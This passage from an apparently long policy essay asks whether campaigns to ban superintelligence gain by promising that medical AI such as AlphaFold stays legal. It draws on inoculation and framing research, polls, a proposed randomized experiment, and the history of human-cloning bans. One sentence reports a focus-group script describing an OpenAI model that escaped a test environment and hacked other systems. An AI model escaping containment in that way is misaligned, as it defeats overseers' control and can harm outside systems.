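John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 results of this kind in 2010. Inoculated participants resisted the attack better than people who had read nothing, by 0.43 of a standard deviation, and better than people who had read only arguments for their own side, by 0.22. The second comparison is more relevant to a campaign, which would otherwise use the space for another reason to fear superintelligence. When opinion is split almost evenly, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations equals about 9 percentage points.

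McGuire thought inoculation worked partly by warning people that someone would challenge their views. Banas and Rains did not find that a stronger sense of threat made people significantly more resistant to persuasion. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners, whose assurances contain no such warning.

Banas and Rains also found that answering one objection protected people about as well against a different objection as against the same one. If this applies to superintelligence, a promise about medicine might help voters resist the claims that no one can define what the ban covers or that China would get ahead.

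The medical assurance resembles inoculation treatments in its timing, because campaigns usually give it before an opponent has spoken. But an inoculation message normally sets out an objection and argues against it at some length, while the assurance is often a single clause. Inoculation theory also began as an account of how people keep beliefs they already hold, so it fits people who already favour a ban better than undecided voters, whom the assurance also has to persuade.

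### Competing frames

In 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied how people respond to hearing both sides of an issue. In one experiment, participants considered a plan to limit the growth of a city. Some read about protecting open space, a strong argument for the plan, and others read about its economic costs, a strong argument against it. Chong and Druckman also used weaker arguments for each side, and varied how often participants saw each argument and in what combination.

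The strength of an argument mattered more than how often it was repeated. When participants read strong arguments from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. A weak argument set against a strong one did little to help its own side and sometimes moved people toward the other.

Chong and Druckman gave people rival reasons to support or oppose a plan, but did not test whether one side should raise the other side's reason itself, as a campaign does when it promises that a ban would not stop medical progress. Still, their result suggests that the loss of cures would be a powerful argument against a ban if people found it strong. It also suggests that a vague assurance might make matters worse by looking like a weak reply, even if it repeatedly mentioned AlphaFold.

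The result also means that the risk of reminding people of the medical objection depends on what opponents say. If every opponent talks about cures, voters will hear the objection anyway, and a campaign loses little by mentioning it. But most critics of the Statement and the American bill have relied on other arguments, such as China or enforcement, so a campaign that always leads with medicine may introduce the subject to people who would not have heard about it from opponents.

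### Whether denying a claim spreads it

A stronger version of Lakoff's worry is that people remember a claim and forget the denial. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation, covers 52 results from 6,878 participants. Corrections had large effects, of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, but some of the false belief remained, with an effect of 0.75 to 1.06. The belief was more persistent when people had thought of their own reasons for it.

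Those findings show only that a correction may not undo all the damage done by a false claim. In three experiments with 1,718 people, Ullrich Ecker and colleagues tested in 2020 whether corrections can add to the damage. Some participants read corrections of false claims that were new to them. A week later, they generally did not believe the claims more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. There is therefore little evidence that simply mentioning the blocked-cures objection would spread it.

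The comparison with misinformation is imperfect because the objection is partly true, as Aguirre accepts. Campaigners can't deny the delay the way a fact-checker can deny an event that never happened. They can only argue that it would be short or worth it. Campaigns also give their assurance early, whereas in most of these studies people read the correction after learning the false claim.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026, and 57% expected AI to help medical research. These people already think AI is good for medicine, but the assurance might still give them the idea that a ban could threaten medicine. The survey did not cover that possibility.

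### Message tests on AI

No message test on AI pauses, bans or regulation from 2025 and 2026 appears to have randomly varied a promise about medicine. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the opinion research firm Engagious, describes sessions the firm held in July and August with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message as they hear it.

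Participants heard one script in favour of AI safety rules and another that was optimistic about AI. Many did not believe the optimistic script's "miraculous claims" about health and longevity. If voters are as doubtful, the objection that a ban would block cures is less persuasive than campaigners fear, and they could spend less time answering it.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Annenberg result, because people can expect AI to help medical researchers and still doubt that it will make everyone live much longer. That combination would suit the campaigns, since they say something similar about tools. But the script Engagious tested contained several kinds of promises, including claims about food production and the economy. A modest claim about one disease might have been more believable.

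Engagious changed its evidence of danger between the two rounds, and this mattered more than anything about medicine. The first script cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the firm described how an OpenAI model had escaped from a test environment and hacked other systems, and participants found the future dangers much more plausible. Engagious also rewrote other parts of the script and did not randomly assign people to the versions, so it can't isolate the effect of the incident. Its scripts also called for safety rules rather than a ban.

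Researchers have run or planned experiments on other kinds of messages about AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions before and after reading a packet of articles that described AI in human terms, described it in plainer terms, or concentrated on severe risks to society. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026 with 1,500 planned participants, randomly assigns people to videos and economic information, then surveys them on AI regulation and other policies. Neither experiment compares responses to the same proposal with and without a medical assurance.

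AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed about 570 people on how reading arguments about AI risk changed their estimates of that risk, according to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*. Estimates rose by 1.3% on average when the arguments appeared without counterarguments. When counterarguments were included, people lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. This fits O'Keefe's finding that an unanswered objection weakens a message, but the survey measured belief in the danger, and a small change in that belief may not change someone's view of a ban.

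The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* reports a test in which American voters judged quotations from well-known people without knowing who had said them. The institute randomised the order so that no one quotation always got the freshest attention, but this cannot show how voters would respond if a particular sentence were missing.

### What the 64% poll measured

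The campaign's best-known number comes from a poll taken just before the Statement opened for public signatures. A polling firm surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is shown to be safe and controllable. Two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

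The poll cannot show whether a promise about medicine helps, because the institute did not give one group a version with the promise and another group the same version without it. If 64% supported a delay after reading such a promise, the figure might have been 60% or 68% without it. The firm says it selected respondents at random, which helps the sample represent the country, but measuring the effect of a message would also have required assigning the versions at random.

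Other polls cannot supply the missing evidence. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* found that 67% of 1,509 adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured a pause and 16% opposed it. The pause would last until governments had stronger regulations, which is a different condition from proof of safety. The three-point difference between the polls could come from the wording, the date or the people who answered.

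Small changes in the options a poll offers can shift support for a ban far more than the promise of medical and scientific benefits is likely to. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. They preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, a position that seems very close to supporting a temporary ban.

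An opponent who offers safety standards may therefore be a greater threat to a ban than one who warns about cancer. The institute that ran the survey favours binding oversight and interpreted the results as support for standards. Campaigners can reasonably answer that voters were comparing two short descriptions and might not trust the standards to work. Support for a ban still depends heavily on the alternative offered, so a test of the medical assurance would have to keep that alternative the same.

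### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would give everyone the same short case for banning superintelligence, plus one extra sentence. For half the participants, chosen at random, that sentence would promise that medical AI such as AlphaFold would stay legal. For the rest, it would be a sentence of equal length giving another reason for the ban. If the second group read no extra sentence, the researchers might mistake the effect of saying more for the effect of mentioning medicine.

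Each participant would then read one of two replies, again chosen at random. The first would be that the ban blocks cures, and the second that nobody can draw a line between superintelligence and the AI that doctors need. Finally, everyone would say whether they support the ban.

The table uses hypothetical numbers to show how the assurance might change support after each reply, in percentage points. The last column gives the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects.

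| What the assurance does | After "it blocks cures" | After "no line can be drawn" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens only the objection it answers | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Helps people resist both replies | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Moves the fight to the boundary | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Reminds people of lost cures | −5 | −5 | 0 |

The first two rows favour inoculation, and the last two favour the warning against raising an opponent's argument. Researchers could not decide between them from the interaction alone, because it is 5 points in both the first row, where the assurance defuses the objection, and the third, where it only strengthens the boundary argument. They would have to look at the two effects separately. The result could also be mixed. If the assurance gained 3 points against the first reply and lost 2 against the second, for example, its value would depend on which reply voters hear more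 often.

Detecting a 5-point interaction takes a very large sample. When support is near 50%, a yes-or-no answer has a variance of 0.25. The interaction compares four groups, so with *n* people in each, its variance is 4 × 0.25/*n*, or 1/*n*. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level of significance, the researchers need:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

That makes about 12,500 people in all. With 2,000 people, as in the Future of Life Institute's poll, each group would have 500, and the experiment could reliably detect only interactions of about 12.5 points or more. With 12,500, it would also have about a 98% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of the assurance after either reply.

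The experiment should include several wordings of the assurance, because O'Keefe and Hoeken found large differences between studies. A promise that medical AI would stay legal might work well while a claim that nobody needs superintelligence fails, and an average of the two would hide this. The two replies should be about equally convincing to people who have read no assurance. If the cures reply were much weaker, the assurance would have little to protect against.

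Some participants should read no reply, because many people see a petition without seeing an answer to it. Their responses would show whether mentioning medicine reduces support when no opponent has brought it up. The researchers could also survey everyone again a few weeks later, since a campaign to change the law needs lasting support.

### Why legislators may react differently

Even a clear result from the public might not apply to legislators. O'Keefe describes many experiments in which the quality of an argument mattered more when people thought about it carefully, which they do more when a subject affects them personally. A member of the public may spend a few seconds on a sentence about AlphaFold, while an MP who might have to defend the ban in a debate has good reason to ask which part of the bill supports it.

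A promise that no clause supports may therefore do better with voters than with legislators, who can check it against the text. A promise backed by a clause should do better with legislators. Legislators who doubt the line between legal and illegal AI can also propose an amendment, while voters can only accept or reject what the campaign offers them. In a legislature, an attack on that line could therefore lead to a better definition instead of a lost vote.

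Legislators also have reasons to oppose a ban that no message will remove, since they answer to parties and constituents. They hear the same objections repeatedly from lobbyists, so an early warning about those objections has less effect. Some object mainly on other grounds, such as enforcement in Lord Tarassenko's case.

There are too few legislators to run the full experiment on them. It needs four groups of 3,100 people, but the House of Commons has 650 members, Congress has 535, and US state legislatures have about 7,400 in total. ControlAI could run a smaller experiment, because it already briefs lawmakers one at a time and asks them to sign its statement. It could choose at random which briefings open with medicine and record who signs. With 200 lawmakers split evenly, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it would probably miss a smaller effect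 in either direction.

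## How a similar promise fared in the debates over human cloning

Politicians made a promise much like the medical assurance about human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, most governments that discussed the matter wanted to stop anyone from cloning a baby. Many politicians also wanted to let scientists clone human embryos for medical research. Britain's Parliament banned the cloning of babies and allowed the research. In the US Congress and at the United Nations, people who all opposed cloning babies disagreed about the research, and neither body produced a binding ban.

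### One technique with two uses

To clone an animal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with that of an ordinary body cell, such as a skin cell. An electric current or a chemical solution can then start the egg dividing. Biologists call this somatic cell nuclear transfer. By the fourth or fifth day the egg has become a blastocyst, a ball of about 150 cells roughly 1/200 of an inch across, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Missourians Against Human Cloning, et al. v. Robin Carnahan* (2006). Its inner cells are stem cells, which have not yet become skin, heart or any other tissue.

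Reproductive and therapeutic cloning involve the same steps until scientists have a cloned blastocyst. For reproductive cloning, they would then implant it in a womb to produce a baby, while for therapeutic cloning they would take out its stem cells to develop a treatment, which destroys the blastocyst. Therapeutic cloning appealed to doctors because the cells would carry the patient's own DNA, so the patient's immune system might not reject tissue grown from them.

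Cloning could therefore be defined as happening at either of two steps. If it happens when the new nucleus enters the egg, both scientists have cloned a human, but if it happens when somebody implants the embryo, only the first has. The two sides largely agreed about what happened in the laboratory, so no experiment could settle which definition was right. General-purpose AI also has a shared first step, since developers train one model and its users decide whether to use it to plan a drug trial or to hack a bank.

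### Two votes in the House and none in the Senate

Dave Weldon, a Republican representative and physician from Florida, wrote a bill to ban both kinds of cloning. It expressly allowed scientists to keep using nuclear transfer to make DNA, tissues, organs and any cells other than human embryos, and to keep cloning animals. This list of protected science seems longer than any in either AI bill of 2026, but it left out the one kind of research that the bill's critics wanted. The bill also made it a crime to receive a product derived from a cloned embryo. According to the Congressional Research Service (2004), critics of the 2003 version said it would keep Americans from getting life-saving treatments developed abroad.

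Jim Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. Under his bill, scientists who used nuclear transfer would have had to register with the health secretary and attest that they would not break the law, and the ban would have expired after ten years. On 31 July 2001 the House rejected his alternative by 249 votes to 178, according to Voteview's roll-call record, *Key Vote 107th Congress*. It then passed Weldon's bill by 265 to 162.

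The House voted almost the same way on 27 February 2003 as it had in 2001, two months after a company linked to a religious sect announced, to general disbelief, that it had cloned a baby. It rejected Greenwood's version by 237 to 164 and passed Weldon's by 241 to 155, according to *Cloning*, a summary of that Congress's bills. Greenwood's version won 41% of the votes cast, compared with 42% in 2001, so the promise to protect research had not gained support.

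In the Senate, Sam Brownback of Kansas sponsored the full ban, while Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania and senators from both parties sponsored a narrower one. On 10 April 2002, President George W. Bush endorsed Brownback's bill and 40 Nobel laureates came out against it (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The majority leader had promised a debate on cloning that spring, but the plan fell through on 12 June, when Brownback refused to have the subject considered without amendments, according to the NIH, the American government's medical research agency.

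In July 2002 Bush's own bioethics council unanimously recommended a permanent ban on reproductive cloning, but it too split over cloning for research. Ten members favoured a four-year moratorium, and seven wanted the research to go ahead under regulation.

Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, tried to reassure doubters with tighter rules. His 2003 bill would have stopped research on cloned embryos after 14 days, banned the sale of eggs and kept cloning out of laboratories that treated infertile patients. The Senate took up neither his bill nor Brownback's. ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.303 in Other Congresses* shows that Hatch reintroduced his in 2005 and 2007, and that it went no further than committee either time.

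Congress could have banned the cloning of babies and decided later about cloning for research. But many supporters of the full ban thought that a law against only implanting cloned embryos would in effect permit laboratories to create and destroy them. They also argued that a partial ban would be impossible to enforce. This was a reasonable worry, because once laboratories stored cloned embryos, a doctor could implant one in private, and no decent government would force the woman to end her pregnancy.

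People who want to stop superintelligence could split in a similar way if those who distrust all advanced AI refused to support a bill that protected medical models. So far they have been more flexible than Brownback. Even MIRI's researchers, despite the institute's doubts about medical AI, put a medical exception in their draft treaty.

### Missouri votes to ban cloning, or to allow it

Supporters of stem cell research had more success with Missouri's voters. Constitutional Amendment 2, which they called the Missouri Stem Cell Research and Cures Initiative, gave the research about as much legal protection as a state can. Its text, in the Missouri Secretary of State's *2006 Ballot Measure*, allowed any stem cell research that federal law permitted, forbade state and local officials to obstruct it, and required courts to interpret state law in its favour.

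The amendment also provided that "no person may clone or attempt to clone a human being", and violations were punishable by up to 15 years in prison. It defined cloning as putting anything other than the product of an egg and a sperm into a uterus to start a pregnancy, so nuclear transfer for research didn't count as cloning.

Opponents of the amendment formed a group called Missourians Against Human Cloning and sued over the official ballot summary, which said the amendment would "ban human cloning or attempted cloning". They wanted the summary to add that cloning for biomedical research would be legal. On 28 March 2006 the Missouri Court of Appeals let the summary stand because it matched the amendment's own definition. The judges declined to decide whether that definition was right and left that to the voters. Judge Smart partly dissented because he thought the phrase would mislead people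 who opposed all nuclear transfer. He would have inserted the word "reproductive" before "human cloning". The state's Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *A Clone by any Other Name*.

Early polls gave the sponsors a comfortable lead. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Stem cell debate goes to voters* (2006) cites a St. Louis Post-Dispatch survey with 64% in favour. The lead then shrank. National Review (2006) quoted two SurveyUSA polls taken 12 days apart, and Missourinet's *Poll shows slim majority backs stem cell research amendment* (2006) reported another by Research 2000. The final result is from Ballotpedia's *Missouri Stem Cell Research Act, Amendment 2 (2006)*.

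| Poll or vote, 2006 | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyUSA, 12 October | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| SurveyUSA, 24 October | 45% | 36% | 18% |
| Research 2000, late October | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| Election, 7 November | 51.2% | 48.8% | – |

The Associated Press reported in *Stem cell opponents to continue seeking restrictions in Missouri* (2006) that the amendment's supporters outspent its opponents by nearly $27 million, but it passed by only 50,800 votes out of about 2.1 million.

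Austin Ruse, who managed the opponents' campaign in its last month, said in the National Catholic Register's *The ‘Clone-Me’ State* that the campaign's first argument failed to move voters because they would have had to judge a complicated scientific dispute. The campaign had argued that embryos were unnecessary because stem cells from adults had already led to more than 70 treatments and cures. This was a sufficiency argument, like Aguirre's claim that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. The campaign then talked about cloning, the harvesting of women's eggs and state funding instead, and according to Ruse it nearly wiped out a 25-point lead in three weeks.

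Ruse had an interest in crediting his own strategy, and a lot else happened in those weeks. Claire McCaskill, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, supported the research and ran an advertisement with the actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease. Reynolds (2006), in *Do stem cells work as a wedge?*, quotes SurveyUSA's warning that it could not tell whether the advertisement had affected its numbers. McCaskill's position worsened by 12 points over the same two weeks. Patel (2011), in *The Politics of Stem Cell Policy*, found that the amendment's fate was closely tied to the Senate race, so some voters may have been reacting to the candidates.

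Undecided voters choosing no may also explain the change in the table. Support in the Research 2000 poll was almost the same as on election day, while opposition rose by 14 points, exactly the share who had been undecided. People who are unsure about a ballot measure often vote no, whatever message they heard last. Committed support did fall in the SurveyUSA polls, but they counted only voters who said they were certain. None of this evidence is experimental, so it cannot isolate the effect of talking about cures or about cloning.

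The dispute over the definition continued after voters approved the amendment. The day after the vote, the Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *Show Me State duped by deceptive Amendment 2* (2006) called the result "a victory for dishonesty and confusion". Opponents asked the legislature to put the question back on the ballot in 2008. One woman said she had planned to vote yes because she thought the amendment was a "pro-life measure", until she went to a meeting about it.

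The sponsors could have accepted Judge Smart's extra word at the start. It was accurate and would have answered the charge of deception, though it would also have drawn attention to the cloning they wanted to protect. Campaigns against superintelligence take a similar risk when a bill's definition of the word is far from its ordinary meaning. A voter who supported a ban on AI that outsmarts everyone might feel misled to learn that the ban also covered a model her hospital was using.

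### How the UN lost its treaty

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning, the cloning of babies. Arsanjani (2006), in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*, recounts how this narrow proposal led to three and a half years of argument about religion, culture and human rights. Ten of the countries that had sponsored the original resolution later opposed a treaty that banned only reproductive cloning.

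By 2004, more than 60 states sponsored a mandate for a total ban, which the United States also supported, and more than 20 sponsored one for the narrower ban. Some diplomats suggested leaving the meaning of "human beings" to each country's own law, as a European agreement had done in 1998. Supporters of a total ban refused. On 19 November 2004, the UN's legal committee avoided a vote between the rival treaties by agreeing to write a declaration instead.

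The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent (United Nations, 2005). It asks countries to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. This wording allowed different readings. South Africa argued that therapeutic cloning was consistent with the text because it protects life, while Britain voted against the declaration because others might read it as a total ban. Nigeria's delegate called it an "inconceivable paradox" to sacrifice one life to serve another.

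Singapore's delegate pointed out that everyone still agreed on banning reproductive cloning. The British delegate blamed the loss of the treaty on countries that refused to let others allow research under strict controls. Britain continued that research because the declaration was not binding. Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence face the same difficulty if governments agree on the catastrophe they want to prevent but not on which medical systems each country may keep.

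### Why the line held in Britain

Britain began to settle the question before anyone cloned a mammal from an adult cell. In 1982, four years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation, the government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee decided that no answer to when a person's life begins would satisfy everyone, so it asked the practical question of how far an embryo could develop before destroying it became unjustifiable, as *The beginning of becoming a human* explains.

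In 1984 the committee endorsed a limit of 14 days, which an American government board had proposed five years earlier. At about 14 days a faint line called the primitive streak appears in the embryo, the first sign of what will become the brain and spinal cord. The streak also marks the last stage at which an embryo can split into twins, according to *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?*. The limit was a compromise between people with incompatible moral views, but it had a basis in biology that they could all recognise. Parliament made it law in 1990. Keeping an embryo for longer became a crime, and scientists needed a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, for any research on embryos.

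The 14-day limit did not restrict scientists at first, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long. Lord Hunt cited it in the House of Lords in January 2026 as a model for superintelligence, because the rule was agreed before the technology existed. Two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, finally approached the limit in 2016. Both stopped their experiments, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* describes, although only the British team was legally required to.

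The licensing system nearly failed to stop reproductive cloning. The 1990 Act had defined embryos in terms of fertilisation, and on 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that it did not cover embryos made by nuclear transfer, so the authority could no longer stop someone from cloning a baby by refusing them a licence. An anti-abortion group had brought the case, hoping to expose how weak the rules on cloning were.

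After a court ruling left cloned embryos outside the control of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the UK Parliament took 19 days to pass the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The Act made it an offence, with up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". This was close in substance to Missouri's definition, but the British Act had the word "reproductive" in its title, so nobody could accuse its sponsors of pretending to ban all cloning. Higher courts later overturned the ruling, which put research on cloned embryos back under the authority's control.

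In 2008 Parliament replaced the Act with a rule that only "permitted" embryos may be placed in a woman, and let ministers make exceptions to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers can pass to their children. In 2015 Parliament approved an exception for a treatment that moves nuclear DNA from one egg or embryo to another, a technique closely related to the one used in cloning. Britain allowed the treatment only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and kept the ban on cloned babies.

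### What made the difference

A measurable limit helped, since embryologists can count the days of an embryo's development and inspectors can check the records. But it can't have been enough, because Hatch's bill and Missouri's amendment also had a 14-day limit. The limit did not persuade opponents who objected to research on embryos from the first day.

Thresholds of computing power are the closest equivalent to a 14-day rule for AI. Computing power is as easy to count as days, but AI training keeps getting more efficient, while a human embryo develops at the same speed today as it did in 1984. A limit on AI would therefore need regular revision, and every revision would give companies and campaigners a chance to reopen the argument.

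The British regulator probably mattered more. By 2001 it had supervised fertility clinics and embryo research for about ten years. Greenwood could offer only a register and a signed statement. Missouri's amendment relied on committees that each institution would authorize to oversee its own research, and it stopped the state from interfering. People who already suspected scientists of hiding their work had little reason to be reassured by either. Sanders and Casar's Department of Artificial Intelligence would also start with no record, and it would have to judge general-purpose models from the day it opened.

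The deepest disagreement was over the permitted research itself. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* sets out the view that an embryo has the same moral status as any other human being. People who hold this view think destroying an embryo for research is wrong in principle, so a promise to protect that research could not reassure them. In Britain they did not have the votes to stop Parliament, but in the US House they and their allies had a majority.

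The campaigns against superintelligence are in an easier position than Hatch was on this point, because hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to predict the shape of a protein. Critics such as Castro and Kaplan praise medical AI as warmly as the campaigners do. That agreement weakens as systems become more general. A model that runs a drug project may also take over office work or help to design a virus, so some supporters of a ban might come to object to exempting it.

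### Where AI is different

In the cloning debates, the promised cures all depended on stem cell research, which could stay legal under a ban on cloning babies. No serious scientist claimed that cloned babies would cure Parkinson's disease, so a country that banned them and allowed the research gave up no medicine. In the superintelligence debate, Amodei and Bostrom expect the greatest medical gains to come from the kind of system that the campaigns want to prohibit. A ban on such systems would therefore give up the gains they expect, even if it protected AlphaFold.

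Reproductive cloning also had few powerful backers. Several drug companies were patenting stem cell technology, but they did not need reproductive cloning and could support a ban on it. By contrast, some of the richest companies in the world say they aim to build superintelligence. AI has never had the unanimity that Singapore's delegate described, and promising medical benefits cannot create it.

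A mistake at the boundary would also matter more with superintelligence than with cloning. If a British doctor had secretly implanted a cloned embryo, the result would have been a crime and perhaps a child in poor health, and a regulator could have investigated and tightened the rules. An embryo in a dish can't implant itself, so Parliament could draw the line at implantation, a step that only a person could take. If the campaigners are right about superintelligence, one failure could be final, and a capable enough model might cross the line without anyone's help. That is a reason to draw the line further from the danger than Parliament did with cloning, which would put it closer to useful medical systems.

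The cures that people expected from cloned embryos did not come. Arsanjani notes that American scientists feared falling behind after a South Korean team reported a breakthrough in 2004. Investigators later found that the team had fabricated its results. In 2007 two other teams turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells, without using eggs or embryos. Many laboratories then lost interest in cloning, and the dispute in Congress faded without producing a law. Opponents of embryo research had always insisted that adult cells would be enough. They were partly right, but nobody had yet applied the technique that made this possible to human cells when Missouri voted.
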